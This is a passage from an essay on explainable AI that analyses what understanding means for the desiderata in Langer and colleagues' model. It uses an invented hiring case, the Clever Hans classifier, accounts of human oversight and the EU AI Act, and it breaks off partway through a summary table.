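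Whether Sam is a counterexample depends on what "understanding" means. In a narrow sense, he understands the system only if he grasps how or why it produces its rankings. The premise is then a substantial claim, but it is false in Sam's case. Critics of explanation use such cases to argue that one can know a system is fair without understanding it. In a broad sense, any correct grasp of the system or its outputs counts as understanding. Sam then understands how the system treats the two age groups, so his case does not refute the premise.

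Langer and colleagues seem to need the broad sense. They leave the philosophical debate about understanding open, allow for different kinds and degrees of understanding, and suggest measuring it by what people can do, such as predicting an output or explaining how the system works. Leue and colleagues go further and count a person as understanding something if and only if she has one or more "understanding-related abilities". If the ability to assess fairness is one of these, nobody can have epistemic satisfaction about fairness without some understanding.

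This rescues the argument, but the 29 desiderata now have a lack of understanding in common partly because the word covers so much. A company with one budget learns little from hearing that April and Sam both lack understanding if April doesn't know the reasons for one decision and Sam doesn't know two percentages. Langer and colleagues more helpfully predict that a person will be able to assess more desiderata as her understanding grows, but this depends on what she learns. The developer could spend a month studying the layers of the network and be no closer to knowing whether the time limit on the test is lawful.

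Even in the broad sense, the view excludes some possibilities, because the model has no arrow leading directly from explanatory information to satisfaction. For example, a manager might accept the ranking more readily because its charts look professional, although she has understood nothing new. Acceptance would then have risen by a route that is missing from the model. Finding out whether and how often this happens would require experiments that measure people's understanding as well as the final outcome.

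### Finding out why an explanation failed

The view is most useful when an explanation has not worked. Researchers who measure only the explanation and the final outcome can't tell whether people failed to understand the information or understood it and gained nothing from it. Langer and colleagues offer five questions for finding what went wrong and illustrate them with hypothetical cases. The hiring system can serve as another example.

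Suppose the company gives Sam feature-attribution charts for 40 rejected applicants. None of the charts include age, because it is not an input. Sam reports that the system does not disadvantage older applicants, but the actual rates are still 30% and 18%.

1. *Who are the relevant stakeholders, what do they want in this context, and do they have it?* Sam is an auditor who knows statistics but not the model. He wants to establish whether the two groups have equal invitation rates. They do not, and he can't tell. An evaluator should also check for people whom the company has overlooked, such as April, who has received no explanation at all.
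2. *Have they acquired enough understanding, and of the right kind?* The evaluator could ask Sam to estimate the invitation rate for each group. If he guesses that both are about 26%, he has misunderstood the aspect that matters, even though he can correctly say which inputs lowered the rank of each of the 40 applicants.
3. *Does the information, in the form in which they received it, help these people to understand?* Sam read the charts without difficulty, so their format is probably not to blame. Their content is, since they concern the inputs for single applicants and his question concerns groups.
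4. *Can the explainability approach provide the right information at all?* This tool cannot, because it only scores inputs and never compares the results for younger and older applicants. Sam needs a different approach, as well as data on the applicants' ages.
5. *Is anything in the context helping or getting in the way?* Perhaps Sam had only two days. More time might have made him suspicious of the charts, but it would not have put the missing comparison into them.

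The fault therefore lies in the choice of tool, at the start of the process, so a better layout or a training course for Sam would have wasted money.

Sam's mistake is plausible. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that many critics find explanation techniques poorly suited to detecting bias. It mentions a survey of research on bias in language processing, in which most of the studies used feature attribution, and compares this approach with "fairness through unawareness", which means treating a system as fair because it does not use a protected characteristic such as age. In the example, the test score acts as a proxy for age.

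Langer and colleagues' advice might not have steered Sam away from the wrong tool. For their fairness scenario, they suggest that suitable approaches would most likely be post-hoc and local, and would either highlight which features are relevant or let people compare predicted outcomes for subsets of cases. Only the comparison would have helped Sam. A more sophisticated post-hoc tool would not necessarily be safe either. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that post-hoc methods cannot reliably certify that a model is fair if they can access only its inputs and outputs. A simpler model that imitates the ranking might treat the two groups alike where the original does not.

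Suppose the company now gives Sam a comparison of the two groups. He can see that the system fails his standard and say so with good reason, but it still invites 30% of one group and 18% of the other. Langer and colleagues say that an explanation process can do no more than maximize understanding, so if people understand the system adequately and a desideratum remains substantially unsatisfied, no explainability approach can fully satisfy it. The company should change the system instead of buying more explanations for Sam.

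The rule is sensible, but the company has to ask whose understanding is adequate. Sam may know enough to judge the system while the developer still doesn't know why the rates differ. If the executives applied the rule as soon as Sam was satisfied, they might cancel the one explanation that would have led the developer to the cutoff. Langer and colleagues allow for this when they say that what people learn about unfairness may help a developer correct it.

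The company also has to decide beforehand what will count as adequate understanding. Otherwise, someone who sells explanation tools can blame every failure on people not yet understanding the system well enough. For Sam, the company might test whether he can state the two invitation rates correctly and say whether they meet his standard. If he passes and the rates have not changed, showing him another chart will not change them.

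## The view that each desideratum calls for its own abilities

If a company says only that it wants April, Sam and the developer to understand its hiring system, it hasn't said what any of them should be able to do. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, see this vagueness as an obstacle for the whole field. They propose to describe understanding as a set of abilities, such as predicting an output or changing the system, and to ask which abilities a person needs for a given desideratum. April, Sam and the hiring system come from their paper.

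Langer co-wrote the proposal, which extends the 2021 model more than it opposes it. Others had noticed the same gap. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, warned that explanation strategies lack a well-defined goal until someone says what it means to understand a model or a decision. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto, still listed the need for a useful account of understanding as an open problem, partly because understanding one prediction may differ in kind from understanding a whole model.

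Speith and colleagues don't try to define understanding. They want a concept that is useful for explainable AI, and they set four criteria for it:

1. Researchers in all the disciplines involved should find it plausible.
2. It should be versatile enough to separate the forms of understanding that different people need.
3. Researchers should be able to test for it in people's observable behavior.
4. It should make clear how understanding helps to satisfy desiderata.

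For the first criterion, Speith and colleagues point out that many disciplines already treat abilities as signs of understanding. Philosophers mention the ability to explain something in one's own words or to say what would have happened in other circumstances. Teachers test whether students can apply and evaluate what they have learned. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they had overrated their understanding. This agreement is good evidence that abilities *indicate* understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding consists in them. Because the disciplines list different abilities, Speith and colleagues drew up a list for explainable AI.

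### The six clusters and how to test for them

The list has six entries, which Speith and colleagues call clusters because each covers a range of abilities whose exact form depends on the context.

| Cluster | What the person can do | In the hiring case | Task from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing | Tell what a piece of information stands for | The manager sees that April is in tenth place | None cited |
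| Assessing | Judge correctly when an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate | April can tell whether her rejection was appropriate | Choose between equally accurate models that use different strategies |
| Predicting | Anticipate the output for a given input | A job consultant foresees that the system will rank April highly | State how a model will classify new cases |
| Intervening | Change the inputs or the system to reach a goal | April tailors her application; the developer alters the processing | Find which values would have to change to alter a decision tree's output |
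| Explaining | Give the causes of an output, or describe how the parts work together | The manager tells April why she was rejected | Find the source of a model's failure |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a whole system, and how they work together to meet its requirements | A developer builds a fair and accurate system from features she has chosen | None known |

Speith and colleagues know of no experiment that tests designing, probably because the task is too hard for participants. Training a neural network does not count as designing it, because the person who trains it can't specify how it works. The closest work they found was an attempt to reverse-engineer a deep network so thoroughly that researchers could set its connection weights by hand.

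Recognizing is a less obvious gap. In most studies, researchers take it for granted by choosing participants who already know the format or by preparing them beforehand. A chart that experts read at a glance may mean nothing to April, and a study that recruits only people who can read the chart will not reveal this.

The clusters are most useful when a person has one ability but lacks another. The manager might notice that the system has ranked an obviously excellent applicant last, even though she could not have predicted that ranking. A person can also learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, yet be unable to change an output, because that usually requires knowing which input matters.

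Suppose again that the system relies mainly on where applicants live, and that people in the favored districts also tend to do well on the cognitive ability test. A consultant who believes that the test decides everything will still predict many rankings correctly. But if April follows his advice and raises her score by practicing, her rank may hardly change. The consultant would do well if tested on prediction, but his mistake would show if he were tested on intervention. Wilkenfeld (2017), in *Muddy understanding*, treats accuracy and ability as separate standards for judging a person's understanding, and the consultant does much better on one than on the other.

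### Why higher is not always better

Speith and colleagues arrange the clusters in a pyramid, with recognizing at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining on the same level. The order reflects only how demanding the abilities tend to be. For example, judging whether one decision relied on a protected characteristic may be easier than judging whether the whole system is fair, although both count as assessing.

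People can also have a higher ability without a lower one. For example, the developer might be able to explain exactly how the system uses the test score but know too little about the job to assess April's rejection.

An explanation tool should therefore support the ability that the desideratum requires, which is often not the highest one. A manager who only has to follow the ranking needs to recognize each applicant's place, and a clearly labeled list is enough for that. If the company expects her to overrule bad rankings, she must be able to assess them. Neither task requires her to redesign the system, and a course on neural networks would take up time she could spend on the applicants.

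### Fairness, worked through for three people

April wants to know whether the company treated her unfairly. According to Speith and colleagues, she has to be able to assess what led to her rejection, and in particular whether protected attributes played a part. Sam has to be able to assess statistical properties of the system's behavior and reliably predict that its outputs will keep meeting his standard. These abilities let April and Sam know whether the system is fair. If it turns out to be unfair, the developer needs to be able to intervene on its internal processing to help make it fair.

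The added requirement that Sam predict gives him a use for explanation that he did not have when he only counted invitations. In the earlier invented example, the company invited a third of those who reached the cutoff on the test, which came to 30% of the younger applicants and 18% of the 500 older ones. Suppose a training program coaches the older applicants one year, so 450 of them reach the cutoff instead of 270. The company then invites 150 of them, which is 30%, the same rate as for the younger applicants. Sam counts the invitations and correctly reports equal rates. The next year the program closes, only 270 older applicants reach the cutoff, and their rate falls back to 18%.

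Sam assessed the first year correctly but could not predict the second. If he had known about the cutoff, he would have had a reason to check whether the coaching would continue. Several years of data might have revealed the same risk even if he didn't know the mechanism, but he would have had to wait for them.

Speith and colleagues say that gaining the required ability is enough for April to know whether the decision was fair. That is true if she gains it, but a feature-attribution chart might only seem to provide it. Age is not an input, so the chart could mislead her as similar charts misled Sam. To judge the influence of age on this one decision, she would also need to know a fact about groups, namely that older applicants reach the cutoff less often.

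Speith and colleagues also use the clusters to restate other people's positions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects black-box models for high-stakes decisions and prefers models that people can read directly. If such models were the only way to ensure fairness, somebody would have to be able to describe completely how the system makes decisions, which amounts to being able to design it. This is a strong condition, since the developer in the invented example achieved equal rates by removing a cutoff, without being able to specify the rest of the network.

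### Informed self-advocacy

The second worked example comes from political philosophy. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is charged with or what rules the court follows. She compares him with teachers whom the city of Washington, D.C., fired partly on the basis of a complex proprietary model, and who could find nobody to explain why.

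Vredenburgh argues that people in this position cannot engage in *informed self-advocacy*, which she divides into three abilities. Representation is the ability to present one's interests and values to decision-makers. Agency is the forward-looking ability to navigate a system of rules to reach one's goals. Accountability is the backward-looking ability to hold decision-makers responsible for mistakes or unfairness.

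She thinks these abilities matter most in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, where decision-makers have power over other people's prospects and knowledge of the rules is spread across many offices. Punishment is legitimate only if people had a chance to follow the law, and competition for jobs is fair only if applicants are about equally able to adapt to the rules. Her argument covers human bureaucracies as well as algorithms.

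Speith and colleagues translate two of the three abilities into their own terms. For agency, April may only need to predict whether the company will invite her to an interview. Once it has rejected her, she must be able to intervene on the inputs so that she gets an interview next time. A counterfactual explanation, such as the one about two more years of experience, could help her do this.

For accountability, April needs to assess whether her rejection was appropriate. Feature attribution could show her which information counted against her, but she may also need to hear why that was a good reason to reject someone. The hiring manager might then need to be able to explain the decision to her. Satisfying this one desideratum can therefore require April to predict, intervene and assess, and the manager to explain, so a tool that helps only April may not be enough.

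Vredenburgh also connects agency with accountability. She argues that it is rational to make long-term plans only if people can be reasonably confident that they will be able to correct mistakes. If April spends two years gaining experience and the company has no appeals procedure, one data-entry error could make the effort worthless. April would therefore have good reason not to rely on her ability to intervene, even though she has it.

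Speith and colleagues admit that Vredenburgh's abilities do not fit neatly into their clusters. They leave out representation because they consider it unrelated to developing and evaluating an AI system, but this seems hasty. Vredenburgh describes giving input on the content of rules as an important form of representation, and April can hardly argue against the time limit on the test if she doesn't know how much depends on it.

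The ability to intervene may also be worth less to April than it seems. *Beyond transparency*, which examines algorithms in government, argues that counterfactual explanations promise to empower people but create problematic dependence. The same worry applies to April if she can only make the changes the company suggests.

Recent critics have questioned whether self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Cordasco and Véliz (2026, *Journal of Business Ethics*) argue that explanations serve self-advocacy only if they are true and can be independently checked. They find that these demands conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. Hiring is plausibly such a case, since nobody can write down in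 advance everything that makes a good employee.

These criticisms don't undermine the translation into abilities, because one can say what April would need without claiming that the company owes it to her. But if Cordasco and Véliz are right, giving April these abilities could make the company's hiring decisions worse. They still think a full explanation is sometimes due, for reasons of legality, fairness or trust.

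### Does understanding consist in abilities?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan objected in 2020 that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what interpretability consists in. Speith and colleagues consider the same objection to their account of understanding. The objection draws support from Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), which holds that understanding is a mental phenomenon and so requires only mental manipulations. For example, a developer who has lost access to the code can't intervene on the system, but she understands it as well as she did before. But on Wilkenfeld's account, understanding is itself a capacity to manipulate representations in the mind, and their practical effects determine which representations count.

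Speith and colleagues reply that their concept only has to be useful, and that the practical conditions are often needed anyway. If accountability requires the manager to explain a rejection to April, a manager who understands the decision perfectly but can't put it into words has not met that requirement.

This answer works well for setting requirements but is less helpful for finding out why one was not met. The manager may fail to explain the rejection because she doesn't understand it, because she writes badly or because the legal department has told her to say nothing. A better explanation tool would help only in the first case. An evaluator who records only the missing ability can't tell which of these is the reason.

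A rival account keeps more of this information. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish *comprehension*, or knowing that something is so, from *enabledness*, or knowing how to do or decide something. Each can be shallow or deep. Native speakers of English have deep enabledness but shallow comprehension when they use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but can't say why they chose one over the other, as is often the case. An experienced manager might spot bad rankings in the same way. She could assess April's case but not explain it, which would be enough to overrule the system but not enough for accountability. Speith and colleagues can describe her too, because assessing and explaining are separate clusters in their account. Buschmeier and colleagues also describe how the two forms develop together, and they expect few cases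 in which people can do complex things with hardly any comprehension.

The opposite objection is that people may seem to have the abilities without understanding anything. The manager could repeat an explanation she read off the screen, or April could guess an output correctly. Speith and colleagues answer that parroting is not really explaining and that a lucky guess is not a prediction. Researchers can detect both by asking people to rephrase the explanation or to predict the outputs for a range of hypothetical cases.

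The choice of test cases affects how well someone can score without understanding the system. If a company invites 26% of applicants, someone who always predicts a rejection will be right 74% of the time. If researchers instead toss a coin to decide whether each of ten test cases will be an invitation or a rejection, someone who guesses has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right.

Better sampling does not solve every problem. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that a person can observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding what lies behind it. For example, someone can follow a decision tree's branches to the correct output without knowing why the branches are there. An evaluator can infer little from this ability about whether that person could assess or improve the tree.

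Speith and colleagues also rule out self-reports, which can't separate a feeling of understanding from the abilities that should go with it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an earlier finding that insufficient local explanations gave users an illusion of understanding, which showed in their self-ratings. Researchers still use such ratings. Many of the measures of understanding collected in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) are questions about whether people found an explanation clear or easy to understand. Tests of ability matter even more when the company that explains a decision benefits if April accepts it, since it may gain from making her falsely confident.

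Some philosophers will hold that understanding requires more than any test can show. Speith and colleagues concede that, for these philosophers, abilities are only fallible signs of understanding.

### When the link to satisfaction becomes true by definition

Krishnan also doubts that concepts like understanding are worth specifying, and would rather work on fairness and the other goals directly. Speith and colleagues would keep the concept, partly because different desiderata may require the same abilities, as Sam's audit and April's agency both require predicting. They also think researchers need a concept of understanding that doesn't depend on whether desiderata are satisfied, in order to say what explanations contribute to satisfying them.

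This independence is doubtful for the ability to assess. Langer and colleagues claimed that understanding leads to epistemic satisfaction, which means being able to tell whether a desideratum is satisfied. If understanding a system with respect to fairness is the same as being able to assess whether it is fair, their claim is only that people who can tell whether the system is fair can tell whether it is fair, which no experiment could refute. Speith and colleagues come close to this result when they say that naming the ability sometimes also describes what satisfaction requires. They present this as an advantage, although it conflicts with the independence they want.

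The other clusters mostly don't have this problem. A consultant may predict every ranking correctly and never think of comparing age groups, so it takes research to find out whether people who can predict a system can also judge its fairness. The same is true of whether a given explanation gives April any of the six abilities, including assessing. Langer and colleagues' general claim becomes much less interesting as a discovery, but the company gets narrower claims that could turn out to be false. For example, it could require that applicants who have read its feedback be able to pick out the unjustified rejections from a mixed set of cases. If they can't, the feedback has failed, even if they all say it was clear.

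How widely the problem applies depends on how closely a theory ties understanding to abilities or interests. In *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, Søndergaard (2023) holds that understanding something means being able to manipulate a representation of the world to satisfy the interests that matter in the context. The representation need not be accurate, so April's false belief about the test would count against her understanding only if it got in the way of what she wanted to do.

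Speith and colleagues make the more cautious claim that someone who understands an aspect of a system *typically* has one or several of the abilities. Leue and colleagues replace "typically" with "if and only if", which gives engineers a firm condition to check but also makes understanding very easy to achieve. A manager who can read that April is in tenth place can recognize the output, so by this condition she already understands it. The stricter wording also removes the answer to Wilkenfeld's point, because the developer who loses her access to the code would lose some of her understanding, and all of it if she had no other ability.

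Speith and colleagues leave two questions to later research: which experiments best measure each ability, and how particular abilities relate to specific desiderata. They have answered the second for fairness and informed self-advocacy by reasoning about invented cases. Most of the 29 desiderata in Langer and colleagues' table still lack such an analysis.

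## What is not understood, desideratum by desideratum

For each of the 29 desiderata in the table by Langer and colleagues, one can ask who lacks understanding, what that person doesn't understand, which ability is missing, and what would happen if the person gained it. Gaining the ability might meet the desideratum, only reveal whether it is met, or do neither. For most of the 29, the answers are simple enough to fit in a table row. Some need more discussion first, because the missing knowledge is not what one would expect or is only part of what is missing.

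### Verification and debugging

A developer who verifies a system checks whether it works as intended. High accuracy on test data isn't enough to show this, because a model can reach the right answer using an input unrelated to the task. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues documented a well-known case in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They examined an image classifier, trained on a public collection of photographs, that detected whether a picture contained a horse. It used an older technique than deep learning, but its test accuracy on horses was close to a deep network's.

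Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backward through the calculation. At each step it divides the score among the values that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. In some pictures, the largest shares went to a line of text near the edge that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this tag. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the tag helped the classifier there too, and the accuracy score did not reveal the problem.

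A map of pixel shares can mislead, so the researchers also changed the pictures. The classifier no longer recognized a horse after they removed the tag from its picture, and it labeled a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture.

A test score can hide how much the classifier relies on the tag. Suppose the test set has 500 horse pictures, 100 of them with the tag, and the classifier recognizes all 100 of these and 300 of the others, for a score of 80%. If the developer crops out the tags and the classifier then misses those 100 pictures, the score drops to 60%.

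The developer could have printed every parameter of this classifier, but she couldn't assess whether it was using suitable evidence. Once she can, verification is satisfied, because it requires only that she be able to evaluate the system. Debugging also requires her to remove the tags from the training pictures, retrain the classifier and check that the new version doesn't rely on something else, such as fences.

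She also has to know that a source tag has nothing to do with horses, which is obvious. But the same method might show that April's ranking depended on a gap in her employment, and the developer may not know whether this is a fault. The hiring manager is more likely to know.

### Responsibility and the reasons for a recommendation

A company may keep a hiring manager in the process so that somebody is responsible for the decisions. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this often fails if the manager can't find out why the system recommends what it does. In their version of the hiring case, the system ranks April, a Black woman, low because of her race and gender. The manager, Herbert, has good grounds to think the system is unbiased because it has passed an accreditation, so he rejects her on its advice.

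Baum and colleagues conclude that Herbert is not to blame for discriminating against April. They rely on the *epistemic condition*, which many philosophers accept and which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the relevant description. Someone who flips a light switch and electrocutes a neighbor through an unforeseeable fault is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Likewise, Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her.

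Perhaps no one else is to blame either. Developers can't foresee every output, and even the least biased system possible may treat a few people unfairly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. Baum and colleagues want to close it partly because a manager who can be blamed has a reason to be careful. They also think that April, unlike someone harmed by a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology from one of the people who set up and used the system that harmed her.

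If an explanation showed Herbert that the system relies on April's college, hobbies and zip code instead of her race, he might still recognize that the college is historically Black and the neighborhood mostly Black. He could then check how the system ranks similar applicants from other colleges and neighborhoods.

The argument is strongest when Herbert disagrees with the system's recommendation. Suppose he considers April one of the three best applicants because of her grades and work experience, but the system leaves her out of its top three. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that any company using an unexplained system therefore faces a dilemma. The recommendation is pointless if the manager already agrees with it,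 and if he disagrees without conclusive reasons of his own, he can't take responsibility for the decision, which is his role in the process.

The first half of this dilemma is too strong, since agreement may help a manager with 40 applicants decide a close case faster. The second half also has exceptions. Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes rely on the system's track record, but they point out that success in hiring is hard to measure. A company rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

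They recommend *reason explanations*, which give the most relevant information that led the system to its recommendation, even if that information is false. Suppose the system has recorded April's parental leave as a year of unemployment. A reason explanation would mention that year, and Herbert could correct the mistake. This works only if the explanation is faithful, so a plausible story that another program wrote afterward would not help him.

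Baum and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be better to have no responsible human, such as when an autonomous car has no time to hand over control or when a streaming service recommends a film.

### What an overseer needs besides knowledge

Even a manager who knows the system's reasons may be unable to act on them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

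- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference. The manager can move April up the ranking, and the company will act on the change.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about her situation, including the risks, the ways to intervene and their likely effects.
- *Self-control*: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which may be impossible if she is badly short of sleep.
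- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, and doesn't share the system's bias or have a conflicting interest.

On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so effective oversight requires responsibility and fitting intentions. Baum is an author of both papers, so their agreement that knowledge is needed is not independent support.

Explanations mainly improve epistemic access, which many other things also affect. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder oversight. Fourteen affect epistemic access, including training, expertise in the task, exhaustion and time pressure. They arrived at the list by reasoning, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

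They also describe a conflict that no explanation can remove. A manager who oversees the system for fairness may have to invite applicants who seem less suitable, but her job is to invite only the best. Holding her accountable can make things worse, because if she has to file a report whenever she overrules the ranking, she may let a bad ranking stand when she thinks she has no good justification for overruling it.

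A lack of power can also look like a lack of knowledge. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. The participants without a choice may have known just as much. But a company that surveys its managers could easily conclude that they need better explanations, when they actually need the authority to overrule the system.

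*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing a system badly, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying oversight work could make fitting intentions more likely.

### Accountability when nobody can trace the error

Langer and colleagues describe accountability as depending on whether someone can later determine who is to blame, unlike responsibility in Baum and colleagues' discussion, which depends on what the manager can know when she decides. In the case of accountability, the person who lacks understanding is an investigator or a court that cannot explain how the error came about.

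Identifying who is responsible is difficult when many people contributed. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the blame might belong to the company that built the car, the supplier of its sensors or the company that operated it. Baum and colleagues separate two difficulties in such cases. Somebody may be responsible but nobody can find out who, or there may be nobody who is responsible.

Suppose one firm's software reads April's résumé and records her parental leave as unemployment. Another firm's system ranks applicants lower for long unemployment and places April tenth, and the hiring company interviews only the top nine. With good records, an investigator can trace the error through all three companies. She then knows whom to blame if the first firm had ignored complaints about parental leave, but if nobody had any warning, she has a complete explanation and nobody to blame.

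Legislators can deal with the second outcome by deciding in advance who will pay. Baum and colleagues mention strict liability, which can make the registered keeper of a car, for example, liable for damage without being at fault. April might receive compensation under such a rule, but that would not mean anyone had knowingly wronged her.

Baum and colleagues prefer to keep a human in the process, partly because there is then at least one candidate for blame who is easy to identify. Their example is the operator of the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator was supposed to intervene in an emergency, but they add that she was not the only candidate. The person who is easiest to identify may get blame that belongs to others, and might then need an explanation of the system to defend herself.

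### Informed consent

Langer and colleagues describe this desideratum in one line, as enabling people to give informed consent concerning a system's decisions, and cite three papers for it. Medical consent gives some idea of what this would involve. Before an operation, a patient should learn what the doctors propose, the risks and the alternatives, but she doesn't need to know the full mechanism. Patients consent to general anesthesia, for example, although scientists still don't completely understand how it works.

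By analogy, a patient should know that an AI system will read her scan, what her doctor will do with the output, how often the system makes mistakes with patients like her, and what will happen if she refuses. She needs to be able to judge whether to accept its use, and its error rates will probably help her do that more than a map of the pixels that influenced its output.

April would have to consent before the system ranks her, so a list of the inputs that led to her rejection comes too late, though it might help her decide whether to apply to the same company again. If every applicant has to go through the system, she can refuse only by giving up her chance of the job, so she could understand everything about the system and still not have consented freely.

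### Legal compliance and the EU AI Act

Executives who deploy a hiring system may not know whether it discriminates or what the law requires. Langer and colleagues point out that explanations could help them check whether a system is safe and non-discriminatory. A law can also require explanations directly, and the European Union's AI Act contains several such duties.

Most of these duties don't yet apply to hiring systems. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms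 the Annex III date. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

Four provisions concern what people can understand:

- *Article 50, transparency toward the public*, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, for example, and mark synthetic images in a machine-readable way. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
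- *Article 13, transparency toward deployers*, will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027. Providers must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately.
- *Article 14, human oversight*, has the same date. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it.
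- *Article 86, explanation of individual decisions*, entitles people to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's part in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Legal 500 describes the postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may have applied since August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so April would probably have trouble relying on it before December 2027.

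Article 50 probably doesn't help her either, if the system only ranks résumés and never interacts with her. Even after December 2027, a high-risk system that was already on the market falls within the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. A private company that bought its ranking system in 2026 might never have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 for that system.

Sterz and colleagues compared their four conditions with the version of Article 14 that the European Parliament approved in 2024. The requirements to understand the system's capacities and interpret its output correspond to epistemic access, and the powers to override and stop the system correspond to causal power and self-control. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent in the article. Sterz and colleagues also criticize the article for not mentioning the system's *input*. A manager who doesn't know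 that "unemployed" can include parental leave might interpret April's rank correctly and still miss the error.

An explanation can only help to reveal whether a company complies with a law against discrimination. But if the law requires an explanation, as Article 86 does, providing an adequate one is a form of compliance, so a company could satisfy Article 86 with a letter that truthfully describes an unlawful decision.

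### Scientific insight

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to explain. In her view, scientists are usually not limited by the model's opacity, meaning their inability to understand how it works.

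One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run on a checkerboard. Each simulated resident moves if too few neighbors belong to its own group. Segregated neighborhoods emerge even if every resident would accept a fairly mixed one. Anyone can follow each step, but researchers can't tell whether the model explains segregation in a real city without evidence about why people there moved.

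Sullivan also compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies skin lesions from photographs, and the other was built to infer sexual orientation from pictures of faces. Medical research independently connects the appearance of a lesion with disease, so the first network can add to scientists' understanding. The biological explanation suggested by the second network's builders has no comparable evidence behind it, and the network might be relying on hairstyles or how people photograph themselves.

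Sullivan allows that scientists need at least a general idea of what a model is doing. For example, a zoologist who knew only the horse classifier's accuracy would have had no reason to look for source tags, so opacity can hide the link that needs testing. Once she knew about the tags, however, she would learn little about horses from further details of the calculation. In such cases the researcher lacks the ability to assess whether a pattern in the model holds in the world, and she can gain it only from evidence about the world.

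### All 29 together

In the table below, "meets" means that gaining the missing understanding would satisfy the desideratum, and "partly meets" means that it would contribute directly but something else is also needed. "Reveals" means that the person would learn whether the desideratum is satisfied, or what prevents it from being satisfied, but someone would still have to change the system. The last column gives the basis for the gap and the effect. "Own reading" marks a judgment inferred from the desideratum's short description, without a source for that specific judgment. The abilities are also inferred this way, except in the fairness row, where they come from the worked case of April and Sam.

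| Desideratum | Who does not know what | Missing ability | Effect of gaining it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Users* | | | | |
| Autonomy | User: why the system recommends an option | Assessing | Meets | Langer and colleagues |
| Confidence | No gap necessary | None | Neither | Own reading |
| Controllability | User: which action will change what the system does | Intervening | Partly meets; the controls must also work | Sterz and colleagues |
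| Education | User: how to use the system, and its peculiarities | Recognizing, predicting | Meets | Own reading |
| Privacy | User: what the system does with her data | Assessing | Reveals | Own reading |
| Satisfaction | No gap necessary | None | Neither | Own reading |
| Science | Researcher: whether a pattern in the model holds in the world | Assessing | Meets, given evidence about the world | Sullivan |
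| Usability | User: what the outputs mean for her task | Recognizing | Partly meets; a bad design may need replacing | Langer and colleagues |
| Usefulness | User: how an output bears on her decision | Assessing | Partly meets; the output must also be worth having | Langer and colleagues (gap); own reading (effect) |
| *Users and developers* | | | | |
| Effectiveness | User: when an output is likely to be wrong | Predicting | Partly meets; she must also be free to act on it | Langer and colleagues (gap); own reading (effect) |
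| Efficiency | User: which outputs she can safely leave unchecked | Predicting | Partly meets; reading explanations also takes time | Own reading |
| *Users and deployers* | | | | |
| Safety | User, executives: when a failure could hurt someone | Predicting | Reveals | Own reading (gap); Zhang and colleagues (effect) |
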